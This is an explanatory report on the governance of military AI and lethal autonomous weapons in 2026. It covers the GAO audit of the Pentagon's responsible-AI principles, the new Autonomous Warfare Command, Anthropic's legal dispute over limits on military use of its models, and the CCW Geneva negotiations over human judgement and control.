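On 14 October 2026, the congressional auditor GAO published a rare account of how the Pentagon builds such systems. It surveyed officials from ten of more than 300 AI projects to find out whether the projects followed six principles for responsible AI that the Pentagon had set out in a 2021 memo. The projects included software that identifies targets, processes surveillance data or helps with tactical decisions.

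KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) says that most of the teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the principles. Six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in using the system in real operations, which is partly reassuring because it means the teams had looked for risks. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the principles. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system once it was in use.

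The last answer is the most worrying for weapons. The 2021 memo is only guidance, as GAO review director Alissa Czyz stressed, but Directive 3000.09 separately requires monitoring for changes that call for more testing. If any of those three projects is a weapon, its team may not know how the Pentagon will meet that requirement. KJZZ's report does not say which teams gave which answers.

Ten projects are too few to describe the whole department. Even if GAO had picked them at random, a result of three in ten would be consistent with a department-wide rate of anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Some projects were also at an early stage, when a team might reasonably not have decided how to monitor its system. The staffing finding does not depend on the sample. In 2023 the Pentagon authorised ten posts for the division that helps teach these principles, but it had filled only three by February 2026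 and was unlikely to fill the rest.

### A new command and an unfinished bill

The Pentagon is meanwhile preparing to field many more uncrewed systems. On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, that would provide drones and robots to all the armed services (The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*). A memo of 30 November set a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to be ready for initial operations. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the department plans to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January.

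Much of the command's equipment may be remotely piloted or semi-autonomous, so its name does not show that it will use autonomous weapons as Directive 3000.09 defines them. Its approved mission is to build cheap uncrewed systems quickly and in large numbers, and the published wording does not mention human judgement. As a Pentagon command, it would still have to follow the directive.

It is unclear how much of this plan needs Congress's approval. Vincent writes that a new command must be authorised by law. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* says that the president can create one under existing powers, but that the Senate must confirm its commander, and that the special buying powers Hegseth wants may need legislation. The memo says that if Congress does not act, Hegseth can delegate the powers he already has.

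The Senate Armed Services Committee included a similar command in its version of the defence authorisation bill for fiscal 2027. Section 917 would give that command its own budget and the authority to run operational tests. This could speed up testing, but an organisation that has to deliver weapons quickly would then help judge whether they are ready. The Pentagon's independent test office, which the directive relies on for realistic standards, would need enough power to overrule the command. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* suggested in early December that the final bill might not support the new command.

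The same bill could put limits on autonomous weapons into law. That matters because a deputy secretary approved the 2023 directive, and the department can rewrite it without a vote. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported in July that a Senate panel had backed such rules. In October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged Congress to include strong rules in the final version.

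Negotiators from the two chambers were still working on that version in the second half of November, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On 'Right To Repair' Reform*. No agreed wording on human judgement seems to have become public by early December. Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse. Democrats, who won both chambers in November, will then take over the committees, as Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) explains.

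### Whether a supplier may set the limit

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, tried to set its own limits on the Pentagon's use of them. According to the company's court petition, summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 and later that year demanded that it be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it gave up all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the technology was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon thought such restrictions could compromise military operations, and in March 2026 it designated the company a supply chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. Both sides have a reasonable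 argument. A developer may know its model's weaknesses better than the buyer does, but a government answerable to voters has a stronger claim than a company to decide how its armed forces fight. In August a federal judge in California struck down a designation under one law, finding that it violated Anthropic's right to free speech. In the latest ruling, on 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a designation under a second law by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the second law defines the risk more broadly and, on the majority's reading, does not require hostile intent. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, but Morse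 (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably grant it. If the ruling stands, a company can still refuse to sell its models for autonomous weapons, but it risks losing the rest of its Pentagon business. NSPM-11 adds to that risk by ordering agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies.

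## The Geneva talks on "context-appropriate human judgement and control"

The Pentagon's directive binds only American forces, and the Pentagon can rewrite it without consulting other governments. Since 2017, governments have met in an expert group in Geneva to look for wording that could apply to every country's autonomous weapons. The group belongs to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the treaty's rules are in separate protocols on particular weapons, including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers.

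The experts decide by consensus, so a single member can block a text. Between 2024 and 2026 they met for 30 days under a Dutch ambassador, Robert in den Bosch. Their task was to write "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which meant drafting rules before agreeing whether they would be binding. In den Bosch kept a draft, the "rolling text", and revised it as states commented. On 4 September 2026, after stopping the clock to get past the deadline, the group adopted a final report containing the last version of the text.

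### Which weapons the text covers

The 18 December draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) characterises a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology "that can identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still counts if an operator has set the target's parameters, as a Harpy's crew does by entering radar frequencies. It also counts if its users only want to damage objects or injure people, so the word "lethal" excludes very little. South Korea later proposed adding "with lethal force", but Panama objected that the law also protects civilians from injury and protects their property.

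*Target Selection by Machines*, an article from the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at West Point, treats "select" as the core of the definition of autonomous weapons, because the word separates them from software that advises people and from weapons that strike a target someone has already chosen. Like the Pentagon's directive, the definition leaves out programs that only recommend targets to an officer.

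In the last week of talks, states argued about a sentence in the draft that excluded weapons sent against a target that a person has chosen. Ireland called the sentence a loophole, according to the United Nations (2026) transcript of the debate. Ireland argued that the longer a weapon operates and the further it travels, the less reliable the operator's original assessment of the target becomes. Brazil, supported by Ireland and New Zealand, wanted the sentence to refer to the moment and circumstances of the attack.

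Bangladesh objected to the phrase "specific group of targets" and preferred "group of specific targets". The first might describe all the tanks in a valley, with the software picking among them, whereas the second implies that a person has picked each tank. In den Bosch kept the first version. But a few hours before the report was due for adoption, he put an explanation on record, which a United Nations transcript preserves. The group has to be one that the people planning or carrying out the attack "have themselves determined", such as a formation they have identified. A class of targets within which the system makes its own choice does not qualify. He added that the definition depends on what a system is capable of, and not on its main function or the purpose its designers had in mind. (Software produced these transcripts, and they are not official records, so individual words may be wrong.)

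The explanation brings the text close to American practice. The United States told the talks in *Agenda item 5(b)* (2020) that the same tank-seeking missile is semi-autonomous if an operator fires it at a particular tank and autonomous if it loiters to find one. Under the Geneva wording, the missile has the relevant capability in both cases, but the exclusion applies in the first.

### What the December draft expects of people

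The phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" comes with no definition. The draft states that such judgement and control are "needed" to keep a weapon's use and effects within international law, and then lists measures that states should take:

- Put the weapon under a responsible chain of command, and have a human assess the legal obligations.
- Make sure the people responsible can anticipate and control its effects, including by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements.
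- Prevent the weapon from significantly changing its own mission without human intervention, for example by learning during use.
- Ensure that someone can deactivate it in time "and/or" that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself.
- Confine it to a defined perimeter and to "military objects".

The list does not require a person to approve each strike or keep a link to the weapon. Because of the "and/or", a timer can replace a cancel command, although the ICRC thinks a timer alone may not satisfy the duty to take precautions. The draft also sets no numerical limits, so a ten-minute search and a ten-day search could both be "limited", and which was acceptable would have to be argued from the context.

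A firmer rule in the draft prohibits using an autonomous weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires in the circumstances. If a commander sent a truck-seeking munition over a town full of similar trucks, this rule would matter more than the five measures, which states only "should" take.

The draft also says that states should test weapons in realistic simulations, train operators in what the weapons can and cannot do, and review any modification that significantly affects targeting. It says they should prevent automation bias "as much as possible". This advice would have been useful to the designers of Patriot, but the draft does not explain how to follow it.

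### What the final report dropped

Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) calls the final report "significantly watered down" and names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on changes. The table compares the December draft with the final report, as Human Rights Watch, In den Bosch and Türkiye describe it.

| Subject | December 2025 draft | September 2026 report |
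|---|---|---|
| Target chosen by a person | No explicit exclusion | Excluded, if people determined the specific target or group |
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment" |
| Relevant law | International law, especially the law of armed conflict | The law of armed conflict |
| Making and transferring unlawful weapons | States shall refrain | Paragraph deleted |
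| Design and development | States must take the rules into account | References deleted |
| Ethics | Due regard for ethical considerations | Reference deleted |

When In den Bosch presented a revised draft on 3 September, he defended one of the deletions, a paragraph on manufacturing and transfer. It had used the word "shall", which some states rejected as treaty language. According to the United Nations (2026) transcript, he told delegates that replacing it with "should" risked weakening duties that states already had. So he removed the paragraph and left the subject for future negotiations. His reasoning is sound, but the text is now mostly about using weapons and does less to restrain those who build or sell them.

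Human Rights Watch also reports that references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability were removed. None of these words appears in the December draft, so they must have been added in 2026 and later removed. On 3 September Armenia was still praising the draft's safeguards on reliability.

The limits on targets, time, area and number of strikes probably survived in some form. Human Rights Watch does not list them among the cuts, and In den Bosch said the report specifies how people exercise control and judgement. Türkiye referred to a paragraph on mission parameters, apparently the successor to the December rule against a weapon changing its own mission.

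Just before the report was adopted, Human Rights Watch (2026) "strongly" recommended attaching "human" to both judgement and control in the central phrase. In the new word order that In den Bosch and Türkiye used, "human" describes only the judgement. A government could therefore argue that a self-destruct timer supplies the control and the officer who set it supplied the judgement. A treaty should not leave room for this argument. Most delegations would probably reject it, though, since one of them defends "human control" in a different United Nations transcript as the way to establish who is legally responsible for a violation.

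The word "meaningful" had disappeared from the negotiators' phrase earlier. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, listed a side event at the final session whose title included "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'".

### A loitering munition, a guided drone and a swarm

The Harpy sent to destroy radars in a valley before an air raid at nine falls inside the characterisation because it selects its own target. Following the December measures, the commander would restrict it to the enemy's radar frequencies, end the search at nine, draw the perimeter to exclude the clinic, and allow one engagement, the most a single expendable munition can carry out. A Harpy without a data link could still comply if it deactivated itself at the deadline. The commander would also need grounds for believing that nothing civilian in the valley transmits on those frequencies. Without those grounds, nobody can anticipate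 the effects, and the prohibition applies.

Whether the exclusion for chosen targets covers a Harop depends on how the crew uses it. The exclusion applies if the operator picks a radar from the video and orders the attack, even though the Harop can also home in on radars by itself. If the crew lets it home in by itself, the Harop is treated the same way as the Harpy.

A Ukrainian pilot who locks a drone on to a truck has chosen a specific target, and the software only completes the strike. The drone therefore falls outside the characterisation, and none of the special measures would apply. The pilot must still obey the ordinary law, including the duty to take precautions.

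This result seems sensible for a flight of 11 seconds, but less so for a drone that receives a photograph of a car and flies 100 kilometres to find it. That drone is also excluded because a person chose the car, but the choice is an hour old when the drone arrives, and the software has to decide which car matches the photograph. Ireland had this kind of case in mind. In den Bosch's explanation does not cover how old a person's choice of target may be. A time limit on the exclusion would have solved the problem, though states would have struggled to agree on its length.

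The characterisation covers a swarm ordered to attack military vehicles in a valley, because its software chooses among a class of objects, but not a swarm sent against a tank formation that the commander has identified. If the tanks scatter before the drones arrive, In den Bosch's explanation gives a clearer answer than the American directive. Under that explanation, once the drones are looking for any tank of the right type, they are choosing within a class and the measures apply. The commander would be wise to set limits on time and area before launch even if the swarm seems excluded, because the formation may break up after contact is lost.

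The limit on the number of engagements could be misread. If each of 40 drones counts as a separate weapon system, a cap of ten engagements per system allows 400 strikes. The December draft defines a system as a combination of "one or more weapons", which suggests that the cap should cover the whole swarm.

The CAPTOR mine also appears to fit the characterisation. The text leaves open the possibility of excluding certain types of system later, and governments that want to keep such mines could use that clause.

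### Türkiye, Russia and the United States

Türkiye accepted the report subject to conditions that it read into the record. It understands the references to control and human judgement to create no standard beyond existing law, and not to require "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use. It also holds that a weapon may perform autonomous functions, including protecting itself, within a mission that a human has authorised.

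The December measures support Türkiye's position on constant control, since a munition that nobody can contact could satisfy all of them. Türkiye's claim that the text adds nothing to the law is more debatable. The law already requires precautions, but it does not list limits on duration or number of strikes among them. If a treaty made such a list binding, a commander who had set no limits would find it harder to argue that their precautions were adequate.

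Türkiye was concerned about the word "must" because it has not joined Additional Protocol I, the treaty that requires legal reviews of new weapons, and did not want to take on those duties by agreeing to a report. It added that nothing in the report should oblige states to share source code or training data. An investigator trying to establish what a Turkish-made Kargu-2 could do in Libya would want that sort of material.

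Another United Nations transcript records the position Russia set out at a preparatory meeting in September. Russia sees no convincing case for new restrictions and argues that autonomous weapons can reduce harm. It accepts that human control is important for complying with the law, but wants each state to decide what form that control takes. That would give other governments little protection, since Moscow would judge whether anyone had enough control over the drones that flew towards Zaporizhzhia.

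The United States has consistently opposed fixed formulations such as "context-appropriate human judgment and control", according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*. The United States helped draft eleven guiding principles in 2019, under which the law applies fully to these weapons and humans cannot hand responsibility for compliance to machines. It also prefers flexibility at home, where it set no minimum for what counts as "appropriate". However, it did not block the final report, which contains the word "control".

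### States and organisations that want a treaty

Human Rights Watch reported that by September, 76 states had called for negotiations on binding rules, and that 70 of them were members of the convention, more than half of its membership. Bangladesh argued that states give up weapons when doing so makes them safer, and that if they waited, new technology would overtake what they had agreed.

Austria was unhappy with the final report and complained that a few delegations had proposed "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute, after three years of work. It still regarded the text as a solid basis for negotiations and warned that another mandate merely to discuss the subject would not resolve the remaining issues. Britain and China put more emphasis on a next step that everyone could accept.

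The ICRC (2026) wanted the experts to keep everything in the draft, and it wanted states to negotiate a treaty in 2027. It also wanted the treaty to include two rules it already advocated: one would ban autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly, and the other would restrict all other autonomous weapons to objectives that are military by nature. Under the second rule, an autonomous weapon could not attack a requisitioned lorry, even one carrying soldiers, because the lorry's military status comes from its use.

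The phrase "military objects" in the December draft appears in a measure that states "should" take to protect civilians, and nobody seems to have read it as a ban on targeting soldiers. In *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots complained that states had not addressed weapons that target people at all. It also worried that the talks had focused so much on compliance with the law that the broader case for human control was getting lost. The coalition would object that no human had made the decision to kill even if a machine killed only people whom the law allows soldiers to kill.

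### What the Review Conference decided

The convention's members hold a review conference every five years. Before the one that opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed negotiating a binding instrument. Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch (2026) and Stop Killer Robots asked for a protocol within a year.

The talks ended without a binding agreement. Around 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to a Reuters report relayed in Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Early on Saturday 21 November, the conference agreed that a group of experts would spend two years developing an instrument. The group may recommend its legal form, including a binding protocol. The conference chose "develop"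 because some delegations would not accept "negotiate", its Swiss president, Julien Thöni, told reporters, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

Thöni and the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, both called the outcome a "significant achievement". Anews quotes Nakamitsu as saying the path to a binding instrument "is still open", though the UN secretary-general had wanted a treaty concluded by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down", and Brazil's ambassador complained that technology was moving faster than diplomacy.

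The mandate goes further than the last one because the experts now have to produce an instrument, not just elements of one. But the obstacle that weakened the September report remains. If the result still requires consensus, any one of the three countries that opposed binding rules in November will be able to block them in 2028.

### The 163 votes in New York

The ICRC also said that 163 states had called for negotiating an instrument in a resolution that the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, the First Committee, approved in October 2026. A year earlier, a General Assembly resolution had only urged the convention's members to finish the set of elements "with a view to future negotiations".

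The vote in New York and the decision in Geneva involved different countries and different rules. All UN members can vote in the First Committee, and a majority is enough. The convention has only 128 members, so at least 35 of the 163 states are outside it. A General Assembly resolution of this kind is a recommendation, so it did not give the Geneva experts a mandate or oblige any government to change its weapons. The vote shows that the countries that blocked negotiations in November are a small minority, but they include major producers of the weapons in question.

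Treaty supporters could get round the consensus rule. Stop Killer Robots points to Article 8 of the convention, under which any member can propose a new protocol in writing and a majority of members, at least 65, can call a conference to negotiate it. The 70 members that had backed negotiations by September would be enough, if all of them would go ahead without the major military powers. States did something similar in 1997, when they banned anti-personnel mines in a treaty negotiated outside the convention. The United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty, and a new protocol would not bind them either unless they accepted it.
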